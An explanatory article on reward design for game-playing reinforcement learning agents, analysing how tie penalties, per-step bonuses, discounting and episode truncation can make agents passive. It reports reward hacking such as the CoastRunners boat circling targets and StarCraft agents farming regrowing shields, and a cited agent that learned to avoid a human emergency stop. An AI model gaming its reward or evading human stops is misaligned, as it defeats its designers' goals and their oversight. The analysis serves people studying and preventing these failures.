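# How terminal penalties and per-action bonuses can make game-playing agents passive, and how designers detect it

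## How game agents are rewarded, and what passivity means

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward that scores what happened, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring higher totals. Researchers have used it to train programs that play chess, Go and many video games, in several cases better than any human. The same method also produces programs that stop attacking, hide, or let the clock run down. For instance, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) trained a program to play the strategy game *StarCraft II*, and it avoided constant defeat by lifting its buildings out of the enemy's range. Such play may follow directly from the rewards the designer chose. It may also come from training that went wrong before the program could attack well, and sometimes it is good play.

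### Agents, policies and returns

An agent is a program that chooses the actions in a game. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. A policy can be as simple as "attack whenever an enemy is in view", but in most current game agents it is a neural network that takes in the state of the game and outputs a probability for each available move. An episode is one complete game, ending in a win, a loss or a timeout. After each action, the agent receives a reward, a single number that is often zero.

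The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the arithmetic for γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86, and after 17 steps as 0.84, so the quicker route is slightly better. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. With γ = 1 a reward counts the same whenever it arrives, which works for games that are sure to end. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a paper on training chess programs, sets γ = 1 and pays nothing until the game is over, so the return is simply the final score.

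Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the return averaged over the game's randomness. The designer's intentions affect training only as far as the rewards express them. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Training can produce a policy that falls well short of optimal, which is important when explaining why an agent sits still.

### What designers put into the reward

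The simplest schemes use only a terminal reward, which is a reward or penalty that the agent receives once, when the episode ends. In one of their two schemes, Vinyals and colleagues gave 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and declared a tie after 30 minutes. Chess normally scores a win, a draw and a loss as 1, ½ and 0. *Beyond Search-Imitation* notes that some events, including the Bilbao Chess Masters, have used 3, 1 and 0 to discourage quick draws. Under that scoring, a draw is worth a third of a win instead of half.

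A tie penalty is a negative terminal reward for reaching the time limit with no winner. On its own it favours attack, because it lowers the return from waiting and changes nothing else. Waiting can still have the higher return, but only if some further condition holds. For example, attacks might often fail and a loss might be penalised far more than a tie, or the discount factor might shrink a distant penalty to almost nothing.

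A drawback of terminal rewards is that a novice agent may never win, and then no episode looks better than any other. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game so hard that a reward for completing it yields no usable signal. Designers therefore add shaping rewards, which guide learning without being the goal themselves.

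The fighting-game agents in *Diversity-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Multidimensional Difficulty for Fighting Game AI* (2022) received a terminal reward for the result, damage terms that varied by agent, and a penalty of 1 at every step to keep them from stalling. In experiments, their designers could not get reasonable behaviour without the step penalty. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a similar penalty to set an agent's fighting style. The penalty is 0.008 per step for an aggressive agent, 0.004 for a balanced one and zero for a defensive one. The aggressive agent is also penalised more for keeping its distance from the opponent.

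Designers can also set an agent's playing style through the main rewards. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (2024) describes an agent, SpaceR, whose balanced version received ⅔ for scoring a goal, −1 for conceding one and −⅓ for causing a fault. The aggressive version received 1 for scoring and the defensive version received 0, with both penalties unchanged.

A per-action bonus is a small reward that the agent gets each time it takes a certain kind of action, such as any valid action. *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (Mohan, 2025) uses a similar bonus in a tennis simulator, where the agent earns 0.05 for every shot that keeps the rally going.

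Extra rewards of this sort are risky because an agent may pursue them instead of trying to win. Murphy's example is a footballer that is rewarded for touching the ball and learns to touch it again and again. One mathematical form of shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but a bonus outside that form has no such guarantee.

Shaping is also less necessary than designers once thought, at least for those with a lot of computing power. The agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learned an online strategy game by self-play (playing against copies or earlier versions of itself). It became superhuman on win and loss rewards alone, though its training games lasted about 730 turns on average. In a smaller comparison, agents with shaping led those without it by 150 points on the Elo scale (the rating system of chess) after one day of training,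 but by only 90 after two, so shaping mainly sped up learning. The designers of the previous best agent for the game had reported that self-play without shaping made their agent too aggressive, so leaving out shaping need not make an agent timid.

### Passivity and its look-alikes

An agent is passive if it avoids risky actions, such as attacking, that a better policy for the designer's real goal would take. A low attack count isn't enough to establish passivity; there must also be evidence that a bolder policy would probably do better. Performance is judged by the designer's goal rather than the reward, because the reward itself may be wrong.

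In an invented game, two tanks face each other in a walled arena. The first hit wins, and the game is a tie if neither tank is hit within two minutes. The designer wants a tank that wins. A tank that would land the first hit in seven out of ten attacks, but stays behind its wall until time runs out, is passive.

A real case comes from Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of each other's pieces. The agent in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) often moved a piece back and forth between two squares to threaten a weaker enemy piece. In some games against humans, this led to a draw when the agent could have won.

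Justified caution looks the same as passivity to someone watching an agent play. In a tank game where any tank crossing the middle of the arena is hit nine times out of ten, and the opponent tends to cross eventually, a tank that waits behind a wall is playing well because defence is stronger.

Mohan's best tennis agent is a good test of this distinction. It answers about 95% of serves with a defensive block and plays a defensive lob on roughly 60% of its rally shots. It also won 98.2% of 500 matches against an opponent of medium skill, so a bolder policy could hardly win more often. The simulator's odds help explain this style. Before adjustments for fatigue and similar factors, a blocked return wins the point outright 9% of the time and loses it 6% of the time, while an aggressive return wins 20% and loses 18%. The block therefore wins 60% of the points it decides outright, and the aggressive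 return wins about 53%.

The listed rewards do not penalize a lost point more than they reward a won one, although Mohan partly blames the agent's caution on such an imbalance. A won point adds 1 plus various bonuses, and a lost point subtracts 1, or only 0.8 after an aggressive shot. The odds and the 0.05 bonus for prolonging a rally seem to explain the caution better. That caution seems justified if the goal is to win inside the simulator. But Mohan also hoped for tactics that would work in real tennis, where opponents adapt, and by that goal the same policy is probably passive.

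Passivity is different from lack of skill. A tank that attacks at every chance and misses has poor aim, and attacking more will not help it. Lack of skill can lead to passivity, however, because a tank that loses enough of these attacks may stop making them. It is then passive if a policy that kept attacking and learned to aim would do better.

Among behaviours that resemble passivity, farming points is the easiest to recognise because the agent stays busy. If the designer adds a point for every crate destroyed, a tank may spend its two minutes shooting crates and ignore the enemy. Dharna and colleagues describe the best-known real case, in which an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more on average than human players. They also describe StarCraft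 II agents that were rewarded for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grow back. The agents were not timid, but they delayed the win by letting the shields recover and shooting them down again instead of finishing the units off.

Some agents farm and hide at the same time. Vinyals and colleagues also tried rewarding agents with StarCraft II's running score, which rises as a player mines resources. Most of the agents trained this way kept the initial mining going and built nothing further.

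### When passivity is reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect stand-in for the designer's goal leads to poor results on the goal itself. That is the sense of the formal definition by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a proxy reward, the one the agent trains on, with a true reward that captures what the designer wants. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

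J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Read π as "attack" and π′ as "wait", and this describes a reward under which waiting pays better although attacking serves the designer better.

Passivity counts as reward hacking when the agent correctly maximises a badly chosen reward, but not when it results from failed learning. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, similarly trace such behaviour to a mistake in specifying the task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. The agent need not have found the best possible policy. Skalse and colleagues point out that not all known examples of reward hacking are optimal under the proxy reward. But waiting must actually bring a higher return than the attacks the agent has given up.

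An earlier tennis agent by Mohan fails that test. It used a simpler learning algorithm in the same simulator, and chose the defensive lob in 75.5% of its decisions and an aggressive groundstroke in 0.3%. It won one match in 100. It was not maximising its total reward, which averaged −13.86 per match, against 81.60 for the better agent, which attacked in about 30% of its rally shots.

Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, shows how similar the two causes can look. The experiment doesn't involve attacking, but the same logic applies. An agent on a five-by-five grid earns 10 for reaching a goal eight steps away and loses 0.1 for each step before it. Pits four steps away normally give a reward of -10 and end the episode. Jueng changed the pit's reward to +5, and the agent learned to head for a pit in all ten training runs. Yet with a discount factor of 0.95, the goal was worth 6.38 from the start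 and a pit only about 4.0. The agent failed to learn the better route because it kept ending its episodes in the nearby pit before it could discover the goal.

With a pit reward of +20, the agent again chose a pit in all ten runs. This time the choice was right, because jumping in earned the best available return, 16.86. Jumping in becomes the best choice once the pit reward exceeds 7.774. Jueng admits to first misreading the +5 case as reward hacking.

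### The duel

A duel much simpler than StarCraft or tennis can show how the rewards conflict. The agent faces one opponent for at most 500 steps, and at each step it waits, moves or attacks. An attack ends the game immediately, and the agent wins with probability p and otherwise loses. The opponent never attacks first, so the agent can lose only by attacking. If the agent hasn't attacked after 500 steps, the game is a tie.

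| How the game ends | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent attacks and wins (probability p) | W |
| The agent attacks and loses (probability 1 − p) | −L |
| 500 steps pass without an attack | −D |

W and L are positive, and D, the size of the tie penalty, may be zero. All three rewards are terminal, and every earlier step gives zero reward. Setting W = L = 1 and D = 0 gives the win, tie and loss scheme that Vinyals and colleagues used for StarCraft II. The probability p represents the agent's skill at attacking. It stays fixed during a game, but training can raise it from one game to the next. The agent can attack on any step or not at all.

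## Win, loss and tie: when waiting is the better choice

In the duel, the agent either attacks at some point or waits out the 500 steps and takes the tie. We assume for now that the discount factor γ is 1, because a lower value would complicate the comparison by shrinking a tie penalty that arrives late. The timing of the attack then doesn't matter, and the better choice depends only on the rewards for a win, loss and tie and the agent's chance of winning.

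### The break-even win probability

An attack brings W with probability p and −L with probability 1 − p, so its expected return is pW − (1 − p)L. Waiting brings −D for certain. Attacking is therefore better when

pW − (1 − p)L > −D.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(W + L) > L − D, and so

p > (L − D) / (W + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even win probability, the chance of success above which attacking has a higher expected return than waiting. The table below gives its values for W = L = 1. The last column is for an agent that wins 40% of its attacks, so attacking has an expected return of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

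| Tie penalty D | Break-even win probability | Better choice if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Wait (0 against −0.2) |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Attack (−0.2 against −0.5) |
| 1 | 0 | Attack (−0.2 against −1) |

Raising the tie penalty, D, always lowers the probability of winning that an agent needs to justify attacking. At D = 1 a tie is as bad as a loss, so any chance of winning is worth taking. Above D = 1 the threshold is negative. With D = 2, an agent that is certain to lose should still attack, because a loss scores -1 and a tie scores -2. A designer who sets the tie penalty above the loss penalty is training the agent to prefer losing to tying, and should expect it to attack even when it can't win.

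The break-even probability is how far the reward for a tie sits along the scale from a loss to a win. In the formula, L − D is the distance from a loss to a tie, and W + L is the distance from a loss to a win. Under normal chess scoring (1, ½, 0), a draw sits halfway, so the break-even probability is 0.5. Under the 3, 1, 0 scoring of the Bilbao tournament, it is a third. Neither scheme contains a negative number, so an agent's boldness depends on where the tie lies between the other two results, not on whether the reward for a tie is negative.

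An agent can have good reason to wait even when ties are penalised. Suppose a win scores 1, a tie −1 and a loss −10. The agent should wait and take the tie unless it would win more than 9/11 (about 82%) of its attacks. The tie penalty lowers this threshold, which would otherwise be 91%, but the much larger penalty for losing keeps it high.

Valuing ties well above losses can also be good play. In *Agent Plasticity* (2026), language models wrote chess engines and revised them based on earlier games. Claude Opus 5 changed its engine to value a draw like a 1.2-pawn lead whenever it was behind by the equivalent of 2.5 pawns or more. In a later test game, the engine was losing, tried to repeat moves, and got a stalemate, which scored half a point instead of none. Claude Fable 5 made its engine raise the value of a draw from 0.6 pawns to 9 pawns as the move limit approached. In one game, the engine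 kept using those values until its opponent blundered, and then won by checkmate. Both engines preferred a tie while their chances of winning were poor, which is the right choice under the formula.

Chess also exposes two simplifications in the duel. There the chance of winning stays fixed during a game, and the opponent never attacks. In most games the chance changes from moment to moment, and an agent that sits still may be destroyed. To allow for this, write V for the expected return of carrying on without attacking now. The condition becomes

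p > (L + V) / (W + L),

and the duel is the case where V = −D. If W = L = 1 and an agent with a 40% chance now can count on a 70% chance later, then V = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the agent should hold off until its chance reaches 70%, however large the tie penalty. If waiting means near-certain defeat, V is close to −L and almost any attack is worth trying.

### Why multiplying the rewards changes nothing

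Terminal rewards vary widely in size. The StarCraft II agents in the previous section received 1 for a win. In *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (2017), simulated many-legged robots wrestle in a ring under the rules of sumo. The winner gets 2000 and the loser gets −2000. In a draw, each robot gets −1000.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant c leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because it multiplies every policy's expected return J(π) by c. The constant also cancels in the break-even formula, where it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The sumo rewards are those of the duel with W = L = 1 and D = 0.5, multiplied by 2000, so their break-even probability is 0.25. The larger numbers do not by themselves give the robots more incentive to win.

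The size of a terminal reward matters when the other rewards stay the same. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" at sumo, with a reward of 1000 for a win. Early in training, the humanoids also received 5 for every step they stayed upright, so 200 steps upright earned as much as a win. The researchers phased out these extra rewards, typically over the first 10–15% of training. For comparison, they also trained sumo agents that kept the extra rewards throughout. Those agents merely learned to stand and move towards the centre of the ring, and they lost by a clear margin to the agents whose extra rewards had ended.

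A very large terminal reward can also disturb the learning process itself, even where it leaves the best policy unchanged.

### The StarCraft II experiment of 2017

Vinyals and colleagues scored a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, so their agents' break-even probability of winning was 0.5. The agents played against the weakest of the game's ten built-in computer players, with both sides using the Terran faction on a single map. They acted about 180 times a minute, a reasonable pace for an intermediate human player.

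The researchers tried three neural network designs. For each method they ran 100 experiments of 600 million steps each, with randomly chosen hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as how far each update moves the policy. No agent learned to win even one game. Among the agents trained on the result alone, the most successful was the one that lifted its buildings out of range, and it used a network without memory. A player wins StarCraft II by eliminating all the opponent's buildings, and Terran buildings can fly, so the weak computer player struggled to finish the game within the 30-minute limit.

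The general form of the break-even condition explains why this worked. An agent that left its buildings on the ground would lose, so V was close to −1. Flying them away raised V towards 0. To win by attacking, an agent must gather resources, put up the right buildings, raise an army, and find and destroy every enemy structure. An untrained agent will almost never do all that by accident, so p was near zero and a tie was the best result it could reach.

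The agent was passive by the designers' standard, since a competent player beats this opponent easily. But the reward was higher for a win than for a tie, and higher for a tie than for a loss, which matched the designers' own ranking, so it wasn't at fault in the way a badly chosen bonus would be. The agent learned to prefer a tie to a loss but never encountered the higher reward for winning.

A tie penalty would probably not have helped much. Setting D = 0.5 lowers the threshold to 0.25, but an agent that never wins is still far below it. Setting D = 1 removes the reason to fly away, but then an agent that cannot win receives −1 whatever it does, which leaves no differences in return to train on. *GameSmith* (2026), a paper on training language models through self-play, makes the same point that a group of actions that all lead to the same return does not, on average, move the policy in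 any direction.

Later StarCraft II agents avoided this problem by starting from a policy that could already win. DeepMind's AlphaStar, in 2019, first learned to imitate human players. According to *AI and Wargaming* (2020), it reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of officially ranked players, only when training began from human demonstrations. It then improved in a league, a form of self-play with a growing pool of opponents. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the league included main agents, which represent the final strategy, and two kinds of exploiter, which look for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole.

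*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) repeated the approach with far less computing power and reported more details. The agent first imitated 309,571 recorded human games. Before any reinforcement learning, it already beat a much stronger built-in player (level 7 of 10) in 90% of games. League training then ran for 57 days without discounting. The basic reward was the win or loss, though the main agent sometimes also received rewards for following human building plans. The finished agent beat two players of Master rank 11–0 and 13–0, and two Grandmasters 7–0 and 4–1.

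When Han and colleagues first copied AlphaStar's league at a smaller scale, the main agent settled within days on one of two early-attack strategies and explored little else, so passivity was not the problem. The Generals.io agent also learned to win, although ties scored 0. A break-even probability of 0.5 doesn't keep an agent from attacking if it wins more than half its attacks or can learn to.

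### Snake, where attacking causes the tie

In the duel and in StarCraft II, a tie happens when nobody finishes the game. In other games, fighting can lead to a tie, and a tie penalty then discourages fighting instead of encouraging it.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A snake wins by being the first to eat all the apples of its own colour, or by cutting the other snake off so that it crashes. If the two heads collide, the game is a tie. One agent received 100 for a win, −100 for a loss, −50 for a tie and 10 for each apple. If we ignore the apples, these are again the duel's rewards with D = 0.5, and the break-even probability is 0.25.

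That figure compares a gamble on winning or losing with a certain tie, which is not the choice a snake faces. A snake that keeps its distance and eats apples is not heading for a tie at all. A snake that tries to cut off its opponent risks a head-on collision, so the tie penalty is one of the costs of attacking. If an attack wins with probability p, ties with probability q and otherwise loses, its expected return in units of 100 is

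p − 0.5q − (1 − p − q).

Raising the tie penalty from 0.5 to 1 would lower this return by 0.5q and make the agent more cautious.

The designers meant these rewards to encourage recklessness, and the agent did play to win. After 270,000 training steps, it won 870 of 1,000 test games against an already trained opponent, with an average reward of 78.13. The wins alone add 87 points to the average and the other 130 games subtract at most 13, so apples can have added only about 4 points per game, or fewer than one apple every two games. If the average covers all the rewards in a game, nearly all the agent's wins must have come from cutting off its opponent. Könighofer and colleagues directly observed that style in three further agents trained with the same rewards and a "shield", a program that blocks moves with a high risk of collision.

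Another agent from the same project played in the opposite style, staying away from the other snake and collecting apples. It received 30 per apple, 100 for winning by eating apples, nothing for winning by cutting off the opponent, and −100 for a loss or a tie. The missing reward for a cut-off is enough to explain this behavior, because attempting one could directly earn at most 0 and could end in −100. The comparison doesn't show whether the doubled tie penalty also mattered, since the two agents played on different maps and several of their rewards differed.

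### When a tie costs both players

The opponent in the duel never attacks. In self-play, the opponent is also a learning agent with the same rewards, and it may be waiting for the first agent to make a move.

Suppose either player can attack, the attacker wins with probability p = 0.4, the win reward W and loss penalty L are both 1, and the tie penalty D is 0.5. The attacker's expected reward is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the other player's is +0.2. If neither attacks, each gets −0.5. The tie penalty means the game is no longer zero-sum, because the two rewards add up to −1 after a tie but to zero after a win for either player. Both players therefore do better if one of them attacks, but each would prefer the other to do it.

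To see what follows, start with the last step before the time limit, when each player must either attack or accept the tie. Assume that if both attack at once the fight is even, so each expects 0. One player's expected returns are then:

| | The other attacks | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0 | −0.2 |
| Wait | +0.2 | −0.5 |

If the other player is going to attack, waiting is better. If the other is going to wait, attacking is better. Game theorists know this structure as the game of chicken. It has three Nash equilibria, which are pairs of policies where neither player can gain by changing policy alone. In two of them, one player attacks and the other waits. In the third, both players choose at random. If each attacks with probability a, the two choices are equally good when

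−0.2(1 − a) = 0.2a − 0.5(1 − a),

which gives a = 0.6. Both players then wait with probability 0.4 × 0.4, so 16% of games end in a tie, and each player's expected return is −0.08.

When the earlier steps are included, a player who waits can expect −0.08 or better if both players expect to randomise at the end, while attacking early against a waiting opponent brings −0.2. Both therefore wait until the last step, when each attacks with probability 0.6. Without discounting, a tie penalty doesn't discourage waiting during the first 499 steps, so it can produce a long standoff and a scramble at the end. In the two lopsided equilibria, the designated attacker gets −0.2 no matter when it attacks, so it has no reason to hurry either.

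Whether a standoff occurs depends on p, the probability that an attack wins. With a tie penalty of D = 0.5, both players prefer a tie to attacking when p is below 25%, so they wait to the end. When p is above 50%, attacking first is an advantage, so both attack immediately. Between those values, each player wants the other to attack first. A larger penalty makes ties rarer but doesn't eliminate them. In the equilibrium where both players randomise, each waits at the last step with probability (1 − 2p)/D. For p = 0.4 and D = 1, this is 0.2, so 4% of games end in a tie.

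Training is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium. Murphy explains that self-play provably converges to one in zero-sum games where both players see everything, but can cycle in games that are not zero-sum. Based on the table, such a cycle could arise because an agent does better by learning to wait when its opponents attack more than 60% of the time, then does better by attacking again once they have learned to wait. The lopsided equilibria are also hard to reach in self-play when one policy controls both sides, because which side attacks has to depend on something in the situation, such as the starting position.

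The nearest real cases are simulated fighting robots. Bansal and colleagues gave both sumo wrestlers −1000 for a draw, the same penalty as for a loss, so the break-even probability was 0. The agents did learn to fight. Humanoids took a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In another run, one agent learned to charge while the other stepped aside at the edge of the ring, which resembles a lopsided equilibrium. Still, the published win rates for each pair of agents add up to less than 100%, which implies that about 18% of humanoid games and 22% of ant games were drawn. The equal penalties gave the agents no reason to prefer a draw to a loss, at least without discounting. More likely, they often couldn't finish each other off in time.

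Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *CompetEvo*, used the 2000, −2000 and −1000 scheme for robots that could also change the shape of their bodies. They included the draw penalty to encourage confrontation, and warned that without it the agents might not learn to be aggressive. The robots learned to wrestle, and some also learned to brace themselves against pushes by spreading their legs. But the paper reports no run without the penalty, so these results are not evidence that the penalty caused the aggression. The sumo environment in *HARL-A* (2025) gives neither a reward nor a penalty for a draw. Self-play without a draw penalty does not always lead to frequent draws. In the generated games of *GameSmith*, where a draw gives both players 0, the draw rate stayed between 3% and 15%.

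One documented standoff had a different cause. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) describes a combat game in which a squad of learning agents and the evasive bot it was meant to fight sometimes both retreated and never met. The designers traced this to a shaping reward for retreating, which could cancel the reward for staying close to the enemy, so they halved the shaping terms.

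Fanti (2023), in *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, trained agents to survive in a walled room with a shrinking safe zone. Every reward scheme gave an agent 1 for each step it stayed alive. In the least competitive scheme, this was the only reward and the game ended only when every agent was dead, so an agent had little to gain from attacking while the safe zone was large enough. The most competitive scheme added 100 for a kill and subtracted 100 for dying. Fanti notes that even with a reward for kills, an agent may do better by surviving as long as possible before engaging, much like the players in the waiting game, who hold back until the last step.

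If agents hold back until a deadline is near, a designer can try to make the deadline look nearer. The makers of the Stratego agent in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* did this after training. Stratego ends in a draw if too long passes without an attack, and the agent's network receives a number r that climbs from 0 after each attack to 1 when the draw is declared. During play, the designers replaced r with

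r′ = 1 − (1 − r)^α.

For α above 1, this makes the draw appear closer than it is. With α = 2, an agent halfway to the draw would receive 0.75 instead of 0.5. The designers left the rewards unchanged and used this adjustment, together with a limit on pointless threats, to curb the back-and-forth play that had turned some winnable games into draws.

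## Time limits and discounting: when the tie penalty comes too late

The duel has so far had no discounting, so a tie penalty counted in full even though it arrived 500 steps after the start. Designers usually set the discount factor γ slightly below 1, which barely changes a penalty ten steps away but can make one at the end of a long game negligible.

### How much of the penalty survives

A discount factor of 0.99 leaves 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, of a tie penalty after 500 steps, and a factor of 0.999 leaves 61%. Longer games shrink the penalty further. A tie in the 2017 StarCraft II experiment came after about 5,400 actions, when even a factor of 0.999 leaves less than half a percent.

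Compare attacking on the first step with never attacking. The reward for an immediate attack loses nothing to discounting, while the tie penalty shrinks from D to γ⁵⁰⁰D. The earlier break-even condition becomes

p > (L − γ⁵⁰⁰D) / (W + L).

For W = L = D = 1, it gives:

| Discount factor | Share of the tie penalty left | Break-even win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.999 | 61% | 0.197 |
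| 0.99 | 0.7% | 0.497 |

Without a tie penalty, the break-even probability would be 0.5, so making a tie as bad as a loss has almost no effect at γ = 0.99.

Discounting favours waiting only when attacking has a negative expected return, because a loss counts for less the later it comes. It also shrinks distant wins, so when W = L, an agent that wins more than half its attacks should attack at once.

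### Visible and hidden clocks

Take an agent that wins 40% of its attacks, with W = L = 1, D = 0.5 and γ = 0.99.

| Policy | Expected return without discounting | Expected return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the first step | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Attack on the last step | −0.2 | −0.001 |
| Never attack | −0.5 | −0.003 |

With discounting, the best policy is to wait 499 steps and then attack. On the last step the penalty is no longer distant, so attacking (−0.2) is better than accepting a tie (−0.5). An agent can learn this policy if its inputs include the clock. The agent wastes most of the game, but it wins as often as one that attacks immediately because p is fixed in the duel.

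An agent that can't see the clock can't tell the first step from the last, so its policy has to treat them alike. It could attack with some small probability on every step, but most of those attacks would come early, when discounting has done little to shrink the penalty for losing. Even a 0.1% chance per step lowers the expected return from −0.003 to −0.020. Its best policy is never to attack, so every game ends in a tie. The same is true for any win probability between 25% and about 49%, even though an agent that can see the clock would attack at the end.

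The hidden clock causes this problem only when future rewards are discounted. Without discounting (γ = 1), an agent that couldn't see the clock would still attack.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar puzzle that doesn't involve discounting. An agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, but after jumping it loses 1 on every remaining step. It should therefore jump at the last moment, but if it can't tell when that is, it does best to stay put.

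Hiding the clock does less harm in many real games than in the duel, where the agent has no other clues to the time. Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent may rarely reach the time limit, or may be able to infer the time from something else, such as the distance it has travelled. A network with memory can also help.

### The Queue of Cars experiment

Pardo and colleagues also built a small driving game in which the right amount of risk depends on the time left. The agent's car is stuck in a slow queue, nine slots from its exit. On each step it can stay in the queue, which has a 50% chance of moving it forward one slot, or try to overtake. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward, but a 10% chance of a crash that ends the episode. The agent receives 1 for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise.

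With unlimited time, a driver who stays in the queue always arrives, after 18 steps on average. A driver who overtakes at every chance needs only about ten steps but crashes on 65% of trips. So the driver should overtake only when time is short. One extra step can change the better choice. When the driver is one slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and staying succeeds 50%. With two steps left, staying first and overtaking only if that fails succeeds 90% of the time, slightly more than the 88% for overtaking immediately.

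The agents learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Agents that received the remaining time learned to optimally adjust their risks to the time left and their distance from the exit. Without that information, agents could learn only a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves for each slot, and they settled on various inferior mixtures depending on the training run's random seed.

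The experiment has no tie penalty. Running out of time and crashing both score zero, so a driver who is about to run out of time loses nothing by taking a risk. The experiment is good evidence that agents need to know how much time is left to decide when to take risks, but it doesn't test whether a discounted penalty makes them passive.

### Ending an episode and cutting it off

Training code has to record why an episode stopped. Programmers call it termination when the game itself is over, for example because somebody has won, and truncation when they stop an episode that could have continued, for example to return a walking robot to its starting point after 1,000 steps.

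The distinction matters because algorithms such as PPO also train a critic, which estimates the return that the agent can expect from a given state onwards. After a step that brings reward r and leads to state s′, a simple version of the training moves the critic's estimate towards a target y:

- y = r, if the episode has terminated
- y = r + γV(s′), if it continues or the programmer has truncated it

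Here V(s′) is the critic's own estimate for the new state. Using one estimate to improve another in this way is called bootstrapping.

For the walking robot, truncation is the right label, since the robot could have walked on. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of only 200 steps, adding the critic's estimate at each cut-off, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. The wrong label can hurt performance. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert could halt a learning agent with an emergency stop. When the researchers treated each stop as a termination, the agent learned to avoid stops at the expense of its task, and its success rate collapsed. This happened even when they set the reward for fine-tuning to zero, because a termination cuts off whatever else the agent could have earned. The researchers then switched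 to treating stops as truncations.

This mistake was once very common. Gym, long a standard interface between games and learning algorithms, reported the end of an episode with a single signal, "done". The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that most users treated every "done" as a termination. In July 2022, Gym's maintainers checked the top four search results for a tutorial on DQN, another popular algorithm, and found that only one made the distinction correctly. Gym and its successor, Gymnasium, now report termination and truncation separately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still calls the distinction the most consequential implementation detail.

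The duel's timeout is a termination, although warnings of this kind encourage programmers to label every timeout a truncation. The rules end the game in a tie after 500 steps. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* explicitly treats a limit that belongs to the task as a termination, and requires the agent's observations to include the remaining time in that case.

Other documentation is easier to misapply. *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, from the popular training library Stable-Baselines3, advises people who build their own games to report a timeout as a truncation, and mentions no exception for games with a real time limit. Gym's standard time-limit wrapper applies that label automatically. The sample code in *Learning Environment Design Agents*, from the toolkit for the Unity game engine, also treats running out of time as an interruption. Unity's *Method EpisodeInterrupted*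 (2023) is a little clearer, because it reserves the command for an episode that "could continue". Both Unity pages describe the effect on training as only "slightly different", but the difference can be large when there is a tie penalty.

### How a cut-off can hide the penalty

Suppose an agent in the duel usually attacks, and wins 70% of its attacks, but sometimes lets the time run out. The tie penalty is 0.5, γ is 0.99, the agent can't see the clock, and the programmer has labelled the timeout a truncation.

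1. On step 500 the agent waits. The game returns a reward of −0.5 and reports a truncation.
2. The critic evaluates the final state. Without a clock, this state is identical to every other state in which the agent could still attack, so the estimate is about 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
3. The algorithm discounts that estimate by one step and adds it to the reward: −0.5 + 0.99 × 0.4 = −0.104.
4. It then trains on −0.104 instead of −0.5, and the same reduced figure feeds into the returns it calculates for earlier steps.

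This removes about four fifths of the penalty by crediting the agent for an attack it will never get to make. The addition in the third step appears in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm*, which PPO uses. When the time limit truncates an episode, the code adds γ times the critic's estimate to the last reward before calculating returns.

The critic's estimate for the final state determines how much of the penalty disappears. If that estimate is zero, the full penalty remains. If the agent always waits and receives only tie penalties, the estimate settles near −0.1, and the cut-off makes the penalty look slightly larger. The mistake is therefore most dangerous when a waiting agent can also earn rewards. With a bonus of 0.01 per step, the estimate for an agent that always waits settles near 0.9, because the bonus seems to continue forever. The target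 for the last step is then about +0.40 instead of the correct −0.49.

Showing the agent the clock doesn't reliably fix this. The agent can then recognise the final state, but it never acts from that state, so training never corrects the critic's estimate there. The algorithm still adds this uncorrected estimate.

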